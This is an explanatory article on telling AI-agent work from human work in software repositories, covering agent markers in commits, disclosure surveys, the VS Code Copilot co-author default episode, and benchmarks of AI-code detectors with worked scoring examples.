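# Telling whether an AI agent or a human wrote software or ran an online account

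## What has to be attributed, and how success is measured

Attribution means deciding, from the evidence left behind, who or what produced a piece of work or carried out an activity. Literary scholars and police have long used it to identify human authors. The candidates now include AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take many steps with little or no human direction of each one. Agents write and submit software, use websites, run online accounts and take part in break-ins to computer systems, and much of what they leave behind looks like a person's work. They are already common in software development. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 per cent of more than 120,000 code repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

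People with different needs tend to ask the same question, "was it an AI?" A project's maintainers may require contributors to disclose AI help, a researcher may need code that only humans wrote, and a company may have found an intruder on its servers. Their question combines at least five separate ones.

### Five questions in one

A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a memory leak in an open-source program. The agent writes the fix and a description of it. The developer then rewrites one function, cuts the description by half, deletes the line that credits the agent, and submits the result under their own name.

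- Did anyone use a model at all? Yes.
- How much of the work did it do? Most of the code, and part of the description.
- Which agent was it? Claude Code.
- Did the agent act without step-by-step direction? Nobody can tell from the submission. The developer may have typed one instruction or forty.
- Who is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent running? The developer.

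When a software project's page shows only a human name, a maintainer with a disclosure rule just needs to know whether the developer used a model. In a copyright dispute, it matters more how much of the work the model did. Someone tracing malicious code wants to identify the operator.

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) calls this arrangement human-mediated, as opposed to autonomous, where the agent submits through its own bot account. Even a bot account doesn't show that the agent did all the work, because people often add to what the agent began. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues sorted the commits (recorded sets of changes) in 3,940 accepted contributions from four agents. On average, 78.8 per cent of the commits in a contribution came from an agent, but only 54.1 per cent of the contributions consisted entirely of agent commits. Both figures are minimums, because the method counts an agent's commit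 as human if it carries no mark. The researchers had to leave out a fifth agent, OpenAI's Codex, because fewer than 2 per cent of its commits carry a mark.

Counting lines is another way to measure how much an agent contributed. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) compares what agents added to 119 documentation files with what people later deleted. In 17 files people deleted more lines than the agents had added, and in the other 102 an average of 86.8 per cent of the agents' lines survived. Neither commit counts nor line counts show who had the idea for a change, so even a perfect record would not give a single answer to how much the agent contributed.

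The question "which one?" is similarly ambiguous, because an agent and the model inside it are different things. Cursor, for example, lets users choose among models from several companies. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for detectors of AI-written code, tests whether they can identify the model family, such as Llama or Gemini, but not the agent. It has separate tasks for telling human code from machine code and for sorting code into four classes, which are human code, machine code, hybrids of the two, and machine code made to pass as human.

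*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks how much a user directs an agent on a five-level scale, with each level named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale and describes level 1 as the user directing every action and level 5 as the user only being able to watch. The scale uses "operator" for a user who steers each step, but in attribution the word covers whoever set the agent running, at any level. The developer who typed forty instructions worked near the bottom of the scale and the one who typed a single sentence worked near the top, yet their finished patches could be identical.

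Finding the operator usually takes evidence from outside the work. Ravich and Fire (2026) point out in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* that a cryptographic signature on a change shows who authorised it, not necessarily who wrote it. A thief with a maintainer's credentials can push code under the maintainer's name. Signatures are also rare. Ravich and Fire cite a survey of 50,328 important open-source projects in which only 2 per cent of users signed all their commits. The provider, the company that hosts the model an agent calls, may hold logs of the run, but outsiders seldom see them.

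### What there is to examine

An investigator starts from whatever the activity left behind, and that differs a good deal from case to case.

| Object | Record it leaves | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Names, layout, comments, structure of the program | Anyone with the file |
| Contribution | Commits with messages, author names and times; the title and description of the proposal | Anyone with access to the project |
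| Browsing session | Technical properties of the browser; typing, scrolling and mouse movement | The website |
| Account | Profile, posts, times of activity, logins | The platform; the public sees part |
| Intrusion | Commands, server logs, network traffic, files left on the machine | The victim, sometimes the provider |

Most software projects keep their history with a program called Git. A developer who has changed some files saves the changes as a commit, with a short message and an author's name. Git takes the name from settings on the developer's own computer, so anyone can enter any name. To get commits into a project they do not control, contributors open a pull request on a site such as GitHub. A pull request is a proposal to merge the commits, with a title and a description. The project's maintainers discuss it and accept or refuse it.

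A single contribution therefore holds code, prose and a log of behaviour, and each can point to a different author. In the memory-leak example, the structure of the code might point to the agent and the trimmed description to the developer. A browsing session contains far less prose. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded how seven browsing agents and a group of people typed, scrolled and moved the mouse on a purpose-built website, along with the properties of their browsers.

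### How researchers score a test

Suppose a detector examines 200 pull requests, 40 by agents and 160 by people, with these invented results:

| | Detector's verdict: agent | Detector's verdict: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Human wrote it | 20 | 140 | 160 |

The detector is right 170 times out of 200, an accuracy of 85 per cent. That sounds respectable until one looks at the 50 pull requests it flagged. Agents wrote only 30 of them, so its precision for the agent class is 30/50, or 0.60: two accusations in five are false. Its recall, the share of agents' pull requests that it caught, is 30/40, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

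F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

For the human class, the same calculation gives about 0.90. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, here 0.78, so it gives the 40 agent cases the same total weight as the 160 human ones. A detector that labelled everything human would have 80 per cent accuracy on these pull requests but a macro F1 of only 0.44. Orel and colleagues chose macro F1 as their main measure so that results on large classes would not hide failures on small ones.

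A high overall score can hide poor performance on rare agents. In Ghaleb's results, AgenTag, a system that names the agent behind a pull request, has an F1 of 0.96 if each agent counts in proportion to its pull requests, and 0.84 if all agents count equally (macro F1). Codex produced 65 per cent of the pull requests, and the system recognises it almost perfectly (0.98). Claude Code produced only 1.4 per cent and scores 0.56, which is the relevant figure for someone checking a suspected Claude Code contribution.

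Many detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a hit. The AUC, which doesn't depend on that choice, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ravich and Fire trained a model to judge whether two changes to the Linux kernel came from the same person, and reached an AUC of 0.93. Even so, when they planted changes under the wrong maintainer's name, their detector typically ranked 50 to 65 innocent changes above the planted one, in a queue of about 60,000. That is excellent for deciding what to read first, but far too weak to justify an accusation.

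Measured success also depends on whether the list of candidates is complete. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.2 per cent for naming the agent behind 33,580 pull requests, all from five known agents. This is a closed-set test, in which the true author is always one of the candidates. Given work by a sixth agent or a person, such a classifier will still name one of the five. In an open-set test, the author may not be among the candidates, so the system needs a way to answer "none of these", usually by rejecting low-confidence matches. AgenTag can do this, with an AUC of 0.84 for telling unseen agents from known ones. Real investigations are nearly always open-set, because new agents keep appearing.

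All these scores depend on labels that someone assigned beforehand. Ghaleb found that at least 5 per cent of the supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, the dataset behind most of this research, disclose an agent's help in their text. The scores also depend on the choice of test cases. Precision changes with the base rate, the share of cases that are truly agent-made. Detectors of AI-written code also do much worse on languages and kinds of program absent from their training data, a problem called distribution shift.

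### Identifying human programmers

The methods come from an older field, stylometry, which measures writing habits to identify an author. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2020) dates its first use on source code to 1989. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) sorts these habits into a few groups in its survey of the field. Lexical features are counts of words and symbols, such as how often certain variable names appear. Syntactic features describe how the programmer builds statements, and researchers usually read them from an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program in which each node stands for one construct. An "if" statement, for instance, becomes a node with one branch for the condition and another for what follows. Changing the spacing or deleting the comments does not change the tree.

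In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues identified programmers by their coding style. They collected C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences in style would not merely reflect differences in task. From each program they computed lexical and syntactic features, along with layout features such as the use of tabs or spaces. This gave close to 120,000 features for 250 programmers, and they kept those that carried information about the author. They then used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each grown on a random sample of the data and vote on the author. Theirs had 300 trees. With eight programs per person for training and one for testing, the forest named the right person among 250 about 95 per cent of the time when all had solved the same nine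 problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 98 per cent with problems mixed from several years, and about 93 per cent among 1,600 programmers.

The rise from 95 to 98 per cent deserves suspicion because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest, the classifier may have picked up traces of the tasks along with the style when the problems were mixed. They also note that contest code could not show the effect of a project's style guide or of several people working on one file.

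Another test used an open set, in which some files come from programmers absent from the training data. A random forest trained on 30 programmers received 420 files by 30 others. It attributed every file to one of the programmers it was trained on, but never with more than 14.7 per cent of the votes. A cut-off at 15 per cent rejected all 420 files, but also rejected four correct attributions among 150 files by the original 30 programmers.

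Accuracy was much lower on real repositories. Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019), in *Git Blame Who?*, took fragments of shared files on GitHub and tried to pick the author from 104 programmers. Accuracy on a single fragment was about 50 or 60 per cent, depending on whether they averaged over fragments or over authors. The fragments were very short, with an average length of 4.9 lines in an earlier version of the work (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017). The author labels were also unreliable, because they came from Git's "blame" command, which credits each line to the last person who touched it. In the 2017 version, pooling fragments from the same account raised accuracy from 73 per cent on one fragment to 99 per cent on 15. An account with a long history is thus far easier to attribute than a single patch, provided that one person wrote everything in it. The 2017 experiments also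 tested whether a cut-off could identify programmers outside the known group. It separated them cleanly in the first trial, but later trials with other groups suggested that this had been luck.

Bogomolov and colleagues' models identified who wrote the code in 40 Java projects with 98 per cent accuracy, but each project had exactly one author, so a model could score just as well by recognising the project instead of the person. They then tested their models on IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool with hundreds of contributors, dividing the same pool of code into training and test sets in several ways. Their neural network identified which of 21 developers had written a sample 48 per cent of the time when each developer's training and test samples could come from neighbouring folders, but only 22 per cent of the time when they had to come from distant parts of the project. The developers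 and the code were the same in both runs, so more than half of the accuracy in the first run had come from the code's surroundings. Accuracy also fell as the gap in time between training and test code grew, to less than a third for the most distant periods, though some of that may reflect changes in the project as a whole.

Newer language models have improved the scores but have not removed the difficulty. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested seven of them on code by 463 developers. The models beat the neural network of Bogomolov and colleagues, but snippets under 200 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) showed too little of the author's style, and programmers who solved the same tightly constrained problem tended to write the same thing. On solutions from the practice site LeetCode, accuracy was 64 per cent for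 C++ and 94 per cent for C#. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this gap to less variety of style in C++. However, the C# samples came from four people and the C++ samples from 142, which must account for some of it.

Studies of AI agents reuse many of these methods, including decision trees. The main finding about humans, that code alone can identify its author, has held up less well for agents. In Ghaleb's test on five agents, with the large classes reduced to a similar size, the added code alone gave an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.89 for the wording of the pull request and its commit messages.

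## Reading the markers that agents leave in repositories

The easiest way to test a contribution is to search for declared markers, which are bot accounts, lines of text and configuration files that openly name an agent. Claude Code, for example, often ends a commit message with a line crediting Claude as co-author, the line the developer deleted in the memory-leak example. On a single project, the search takes seconds and needs no trained classifier. A match usually shows both that someone used a model and which agent it was.

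### Four types of marker

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched for markers in World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and sorted the markers into four types.

Some agents, such as the open-source coding agent OpenHands, have a bot account with a fixed name and email address that appear as the author of each commit. To find OpenHands commits, Khosravani and Mockus looked up the exact address in the archive's list of authors. The lookup is fast and very precise, but it misses everything an agent commits under its user's name.

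Other agents put text in the commit message. Claude Code usually adds a trailer, a structured line at the end of the message, that reads "Co-authored-by: Claude" and gives an Anthropic email address. Researchers search all the messages for text patterns based on known phrases, so they miss any phrase they don't know. For Replit, a service for building apps, Khosravani and Mockus report 385,668 commits with the words "Generated by Replit" in the first snapshot, but the same pattern matched only four in the second, one of them genuine. When they added Replit's standard trailer, "Replit-Commit-Author:", the count for the second snapshot rose to 312,705. They did not hand-check the first snapshot, so its figure is hard to interpret. A pattern can also be too loose. Their first one for Codex matched any mention of "codex", including in the names of unrelated projects and data fields.

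A third type of marker is a suffix on the author's name. Aider, a coding tool that runs in the terminal, adds "(aider)" to the developer's own name. World of Code normally merges different spellings of one person's name, which would have hidden the suffix, so Khosravani and Mockus scanned the names as Git had recorded them. They found 355 developers with 25,215 commits in the first snapshot, although the whole archive held only four Aider configuration files. The scan misses developers who leave the suffix off. Searching author names for "Claude" can also match people with that name, and none of the eight matches sampled in one snapshot was the agent.

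Finally, some agents leave almost nothing in the commits and can be detected only by a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or .cursorrules, which typically holds instructions for the agent. A search for these exact file names found Cursor's file in 28,909 projects in the first snapshot, even though none of the commits named Cursor. The search misses agents that need no file, and it goes out of date quickly. For example, that snapshot contained no CLAUDE.md files because Claude Code did not yet exist.

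A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote or whether it ever ran. Among 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in April 2026, 63.6 per cent also had at least one commit marked as Claude's. People in the other projects may have used Claude without leaving a mark, or may not have used it.

For a single project, `git log` can find the first three types. For example, `git log --grep='Co-authored-by: Copilot'` lists the commits whose messages contain that text, and `git log --author` searches author names and email addresses in the same way.

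### Checking the matches by hand

Khosravani and Mockus labelled samples of the matches as genuine or false. They report 495 labels, but the samples they list add up to 485.

| Marker | Genuine, October 2025 | Genuine, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Text in commit message | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Suffix on author name | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | not sampled | 92.0% of 50 |

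With 92 samples, the true precision behind a perfect score could be as low as 96 per cent. The figures for message text pool several agents, with up to 30 samples for some and eight for others, regardless of how many commits each agent made. A pooled precision of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of all matches were false, and it can't be used as an error rate for Claude Code or any other single agent.

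A genuine marker also doesn't prove that an agent wrote the commit. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 genuine matches in message text and judged that 139 commits were the agent's own and seven, or 4.8 per cent, were human work that carried an agent's co-author line. They judged from the commit message and the project's address, without a record of the session that produced the code, and they counted commits that the agent had only "auto-formatted" as its own. They recommend reading a match as "agent-touched", which seems right. The share of human work among all marked commits could be quite different from the 4.8 per cent in their sample.

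### Commits and pull requests show different agents

The number of Claude Code commits found depends heavily on the marker used. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching for Claude Code's bot address found 28,154 commits, only 3.3 per cent of the 850,157 found by the address and text searches combined. In the April 2026 snapshot, the address search found 4.0 per cent of a combined 886,122.

The text search alone would have found about 99 per cent of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus counted, because most of the commits under the bot address also carried the text. Their conclusion that no single method captures more than a fraction of AI activity is therefore too strong for Claude Code, though it is true across all the agents. The thirtyfold undercount comes from relying on the bot account, as many adoption studies have done. No one knows how many Claude Code commits carry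 no marker, so even the combined total is a minimum.

The same figures show that the author field reveals little about who wrote the code. About 97 per cent of the marked Claude Code commits did not have Claude's address in that field. Nearly all the commits in the hand-checked sample of message text looked like an agent's own work, though that sample mixed several agents together. When a commit has a human name in the author field and lists Claude as "co-author", Claude could still have written every line.

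Pull requests give different results again. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The commit counts below run a few months later, but the differences are far too large for that to explain.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
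| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Marked commits and pull-request data barely overlap for some agents. When Khosravani and Mockus looked only at Claude Code commits from the period AIDev covers, 79 per cent of the projects they found were missing from the pull-request data. Codex had opened pull requests in 84,704 projects, and marked commits revealed 37 of them.

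Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the agents. Claude Code and Devin tend to commit directly to a project, while Codex and Cursor work through pull requests, which maintainers often "squash", replacing the request's commits with a single one that may no longer mention the agent. Squashing can't fully explain this for Codex, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found hardly any marks on its commits even inside accepted pull requests. A maintainer who checks only the merged history may miss an agent whose name is visible on the pull request's page.

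The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. Devin, which is common in both, added new features in 45 per cent of its classifiable pull requests but only 21 per cent of its classifiable commits, where bug fixes were much more common. An investigator's expectations about the kind of work an agent does may therefore only reflect which of the two earlier researchers studied.

### How common disclosure is

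Markers are easier to interpret if one knows how often contributors leave them. In *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, the analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits to 15 open-source projects in the first half of 2026. Less than 1 per cent of them listed an agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. RedMonk presents this as a minimum, because nobody can count the AI-written code that people submit as their own.

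A much larger survey in August 2026 covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen registries, the public catalogues from which programmers download ready-made components. It counted two more signals, "Assisted-by" trailers that name an AI tool and attribution formats specific to particular tools. In the first half of 2026, 4.13 per cent of commits had at least one of the four signals.

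Most of the gap between 1 and 4 per cent comes from the choice of projects. Counting all four signals in RedMonk's 15 projects raised the rate only from 0.54 to 1.05 per cent, while counting only RedMonk's two signals in the larger sample gave 3.57 per cent. RedMonk had favoured projects written in C, an old language common in basic infrastructure. The package registries added many smaller and newer projects, often run by companies.

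The survey's monthly rate rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. Commits with an agent as author were near 0.4 per cent in both months, and nearly all the growth came from people crediting an AI tool with helping. Claude Code's co-author lines alone rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March. RedMonk points out that such a rise can mean that more people are using agents or that more tools are writing markers, and the counts can't separate the two.

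Few projects are close to these averages. Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year, 2,846 had no marker, while ten repositories contained 40.8 per cent of the marked commits. The rate for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, was 6.84 per cent, but it fell to 0.88 per cent when the repositories of Microsoft and its related projects were excluded. A maintainer who wants to know whether a marker is unusual would do better to look at the project's own history than at any of these averages.

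The survey found configuration files in 353 repositories, and 125 of those (about 35 per cent) had no marked commit all year. This is close to the result of the World of Code census, in which Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude commits in 36.4 per cent of the projects with a Claude file.

The survey also turned up some false matches. People use "Assisted-by" to thank other people, so the scanner had to check whether the name belonged to a tool. One package, a nine-year-old utility, listed a repository address that GitHub had since reassigned to an unrelated blockchain project. Without a check on the repository's identity, the survey would have attributed that project's 273 AI markers to the utility.

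### Markers that people delete, type or never see

Nearly all these markers are plain text. Removing one takes a few keystrokes and also makes it harder for trained classifiers to name the agent. Someone other than the contributor may remove it. The Linux kernel project asks people who used AI tools to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and the model's version, but Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentions that at least one maintainer strips these trailers before applying a patch. A kernel commit without the trailer may therefore come from someone who used an AI tool and disclosed it.

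Corbet was circulating a proposal by another developer, Christian Brauner, to shorten the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming the model gives companies free advertising and adds little useful information. With the shorter trailer, readers could still tell that someone had used a model, but not which one.

Kernel developers also disagree about whether to ask for disclosure at all. In an exchange three weeks earlier, Vlastimil Babka argued that the rule is unenforceable, because contributors can deny having used a model, and that it penalises the honest ones. Stoakes (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, replied that the trailers gave him an easy way to raise the subject during review, and that some information is better than none. Both points seem correct. The trailer helps a reviewer deal with people who disclose, but a missing trailer is very weak evidence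 that no model was used.

Adding a false marker is just as easy. Anyone can type a co-author line or set Git's author address to Anthropic's. The perfect score for bot accounts in the hand-checked samples shows only that the address belonged to the agent, not that the agent made the commit. A pull request opened by a bot account on GitHub is better evidence, since whoever opened it needed access to that account. Some tools try to avoid the weakness of plain-text markers by recording where code came from as it is written.

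Software can also add a marker without the developer noticing. In March 2026 Microsoft gave Visual Studio Code (VS Code), its widely used code editor, a setting that credits Copilot as co-author when a commit includes AI-generated code. The release notes, VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), list three values: "off", the default; "chatAndAgent", for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode; and "all", which also includes the short completions Copilot suggests as someone types.

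The default then changed three times in under three weeks. Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, a security vendor's account, traces the changes through the editor's public pull requests. On 16 April the developers switched the default from "off" to "all", and on 27 April they narrowed it to "chatAndAgent". Two days later, *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) announced that co-authoring was on by default for chat and agent work.

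By then users were complaining that the line appeared in commits written entirely without Copilot, which It's FOSS also reported in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. According to Heise's *WTF*, some people deleted the line from their commit messages and found it there again after publishing. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved.

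Dmitriy Vasyura, who had reviewed the change, apologised. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, Vasyura said the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI" and promised to restore the old default in version 1.119. Penligent reports that the developers restored it on 3 May and also stopped the editor from tracking AI contributions when a user has disabled its AI features. Microsoft released version 1.119 on 6 May, but its release notes, VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), don't mention the reversal. The current documentation, VS Code's *Staging and committing changes*, again lists "off" as the default. It also says the setting doesn't affect commits made from the terminal or with other Git programs, so a user who turns it on can still produce unmarked commits.

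The reversal did not change commits that people had already published. Correcting a published message means rewriting the project's shared history, which VS Code's documentation warns against because it can disrupt everyone else's copies. Most projects have probably left the line in place, but at least one team wanted it removed. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue on the code site of the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, is a request to remove a Copilot line that the editor had added by accident.

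The episode also undermines RedMonk's claim that its count could only err by missing AI-written code, because the faulty default was active during the half-year RedMonk measured. A Copilot co-author line from the second half of April or early May 2026 is weak evidence unless something else connects the commit to Copilot. So is a line in a later commit by anyone who was slow to update the editor.

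## Testing the code itself

When a contribution has no marker, or only one that anybody could have typed, an investigator can still examine the code. Detectors of AI-written code take source code and return a label or a score, without needing the author's name or the project's history. They do very well on code that resembles their training examples, but many do worse than chance on unfamiliar code, usually because they label human-written code as AI-written.

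### Three ways to measure a snippet

Take this invented Python function, which averages the positive numbers in a list:

```python
# Calculate the average of the positive numbers
def average_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > 0:
            total += number
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else 0
```

Someone in a programming contest might write it like this instead:

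```python
def f(a):
    p = [x for x in a if x > 0]
    return sum(p) / len(p) if p else 0
```

The simplest detectors measure style. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 30 features. One is the comment ratio, the share of lines that are comments. It is 1/9, or 0.11, for the first function. Another is the share of words in the comments that are verbs. The first function's comment has seven words and one verb, "calculate", which gives 0.14. Both features are zero for the second function. Other features describe whitespace, names (7.8 characters on average in the first function, one in the second) or the shape of the syntax tree. Cyclomatic complexity, for instance, is one plus the number of points where the program can branch. The first function has a loop, an "if" and a conditional return, so its complexity is 4.

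A classifier then turns the features into a label. Yotkova and colleagues settled on a two-level decision tree that uses only the two comment features, because most of the others added little or fitted quirks of the training data. Orel and colleagues found that names like "answer", "result" and "index" pushed one of their classifiers towards AI, while short ones like "li", "pos" and "cur" pushed it towards a person. By these measures, the first function looks AI-written and the second looks human-written. But plenty of people write descriptive names and comments, and a model will write the terse version if someone asks for it.

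A second method measures how predictable the code is to a language model. The model reads the code from the start and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that where the first variable name appears, it gives "total" a probability of 0.6, "result" 0.3 and "s" 0.1. The natural logarithms of these are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.90. An author who writes "total" is 0.39 above that average, and one who writes "s" is 1.40 below it. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector of this kind, adds up the differences over the whole text and divides by the spread one would expect:

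score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected log-probabilities) / standard deviation

A high score means the author kept choosing what the model would have chosen, which suggests that the author is a machine. The method needs no labelled examples, but it works better on prose than on code. For example, after "for number", Python's grammar leaves "in" as almost the only option, so people and models write the same thing. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) attribute the poor record of such methods on code to this regularity.

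Most recent detectors are fine-tuned encoders, which are neural networks that convert text into a list of numbers representing its content. CodeBERT, a common choice, has 125 million parameters and learned from six programming languages, partly by filling in hidden tokens. To turn it into a detector, researchers add a small output layer and adjust the whole network to reduce its errors on thousands of labelled samples. Given the first function, the detector might return a 0.93 probability of AI authorship without an explanation.

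Encoders can read only a limited number of tokens at once, often 512. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) therefore splits longer files into overlapping chunks of about 900 characters, scores up to six of them, and combines the scores. Other researchers fine-tune larger models of the kind that power chatbots. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) prompts such a model with the question of whether the code was machine-generated and compares the probabilities it gives to the answers "0" and "1".

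### AICD Bench

AICD Bench, which Orel and colleagues released in February 2026, tests all three methods on code unlike the training data. It has two million samples in nine programming languages, and the AI-written ones come from 77 models in 11 families. Much of the data comes from an earlier collection, which Orel, Paul, Gurevych and colleagues (2025) describe in *Droid*. To make new samples, the researchers mostly gave models instructions derived from existing human code, or the comments that described it.

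The first of its three tasks is to tell human code from AI code. Detectors train on 500,000 samples in Python, Java and C++, all of them solutions to algorithmic problems of the sort set in contests. The test has a million samples and adds other languages, such as C, Go and JavaScript, and other kinds of program, namely research code and general-purpose software. Orel and colleagues call the kind of program its "domain". They averaged the macro F1 of their detectors in four settings:

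| Domain | Language | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | New | 0.42 |
| New | New | 0.21 |
| New | Familiar | 0.20 |

Detectors do worse on code in a new language and much worse on code from a new domain. Once the domain is new, a new language makes little further difference. The 0.63 average on familiar code has a standard deviation of 0.30, because some neural detectors were nearly perfect on it while others were poor.

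Over the whole test, all 15 trained detectors scored below random guessing, which scores 0.457. The six neural encoders scored between 0.255 and 0.341. The best trained detector scored 0.431. It was a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.450 with no training.

Always answering "human" on this test scores 0.438, which implies that about 78 per cent of the samples are human. Always answering "AI" would then score 0.180. Six of the 15 trained detectors scored exactly that, so they almost certainly labelled everything as AI. The support vector machine scored about the same as always answering "human". Orel and colleagues attribute its lead to the naming habits it learned, which carry over between languages. That may be right, but a classifier that rarely answered "AI" would also have beaten the others.

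The best result on this task came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for it. It reached a macro F1 of 0.6231 when the prompt listed signs of human and AI authorship, such as leftover to-do notes or uniform comments, and 0.5715 when the prompt only asked the question. Orel and colleagues write that the longer prompts consistently helped, but the score of a second model, Gemma 3, fell from 0.5845 to 0.5494 with the longer prompt. They tested both models on only 5 per cent of the data. Gemini's score is still too low to support an accusation, although it shows that a model with broad knowledge of programming can avoid some of the mistakes that narrow training causes.

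### Why human code gets flagged

Orel and colleagues also looked for samples that every detector got wrong, and all the ones they found were written by humans. They conclude that detectors recognise AI code well but handle the variety of human code poorly.

It was almost guaranteed that no AI sample would get past every detector, because the six detectors that scored 0.180 appear to have answered "AI" every time, and even one such detector would catch all the AI code. The human samples that every detector labeled as AI are more informative, because even the detectors less prone to answering "AI" got them wrong. Several are very short contest solutions, including one of two lines, which give a detector almost nothing to work with. Another is a longer solution built around a standard text-hashing routine.

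Orel and colleagues traced which tokens influenced the neural detectors and found that the detectors relied heavily on boilerplate from contest code, such as "#include" lines and "class Solution". In new domains, explanatory words and comment marks often led the detectors to mislabel human code as AI-written. This would explain why they do poorly on research code, since scientists tend to write long explanatory comments.

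Small patches may be even harder to test than the benchmark suggests. Its filters were meant to remove samples under six lines, and its median sample has nearly 40, while the GitHub fragments that Dauber and colleagues studied averaged 4.9 lines. Chauhan and Nur found that cutting the input from 512 tokens to 64 lowered their detector's macro F1 from 0.993 to 0.946 on familiar code. That drop is modest, but nobody has shown that it would be as small on unfamiliar code.

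The bias towards answering "machine" comes from training, and models that haven't been fine-tuned can be biased towards answering "human". Berdichevsky and colleagues tested several models without fine-tuning. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, was usually right when it answered "machine", with a precision of 0.91, but it caught only 3.5 per cent of the machine-written samples, so a negative result from such a detector is almost no evidence of who wrote the code.

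### SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language technology. Some of the AICD Bench researchers ran one on AI-written code for 2026, and the call for participation, ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, lists academic integrity, hiring and software security as the reasons. Its three subtasks resemble the benchmark's. In Subtask A, entrants distinguish human code from machine code. They train on Python, C++ and Java code from algorithmic problems, and the test set includes new languages and domains. In Subtask B, they identify the model family that wrote the code. Subtask C adds mixed human and machine code, and machine code made to look human.

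The competitors' reports show the same drop in performance on unfamiliar code. In this table, the validation samples resemble the training data, but most of the test samples do not.

| System for Subtask A | Validation macro F1 | Test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Nur, encoder | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.450 |
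| Yotkova and colleagues, GraphCodeBERT encoder | 0.982 | 0.251 |

The models in the second and third rows perform almost identically in validation, but on new code one is fairly good and the other is useless. If a vendor reported only accuracy on familiar data, a customer couldn't tell which of the two they were buying.

Chauhan and Nur's 0.845, the highest test score in the table, needs some caution. They give no rank for it, although it is far above the 0.737 that placed Ispas and Nisioi sixth of 81 teams. Chauhan and Nur's results for each class imply that the test set was roughly half human and half machine code and that overall accuracy was about 85 per cent, but they report 89 per cent. By their own figures, the detector labelled 24 per cent of the human samples as machine-written, and they warn that a person should review its results before any serious decision. Berdichevsky and colleagues'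 0.789 comes from a larger model than their official entry, which scored 0.730 on the same test.

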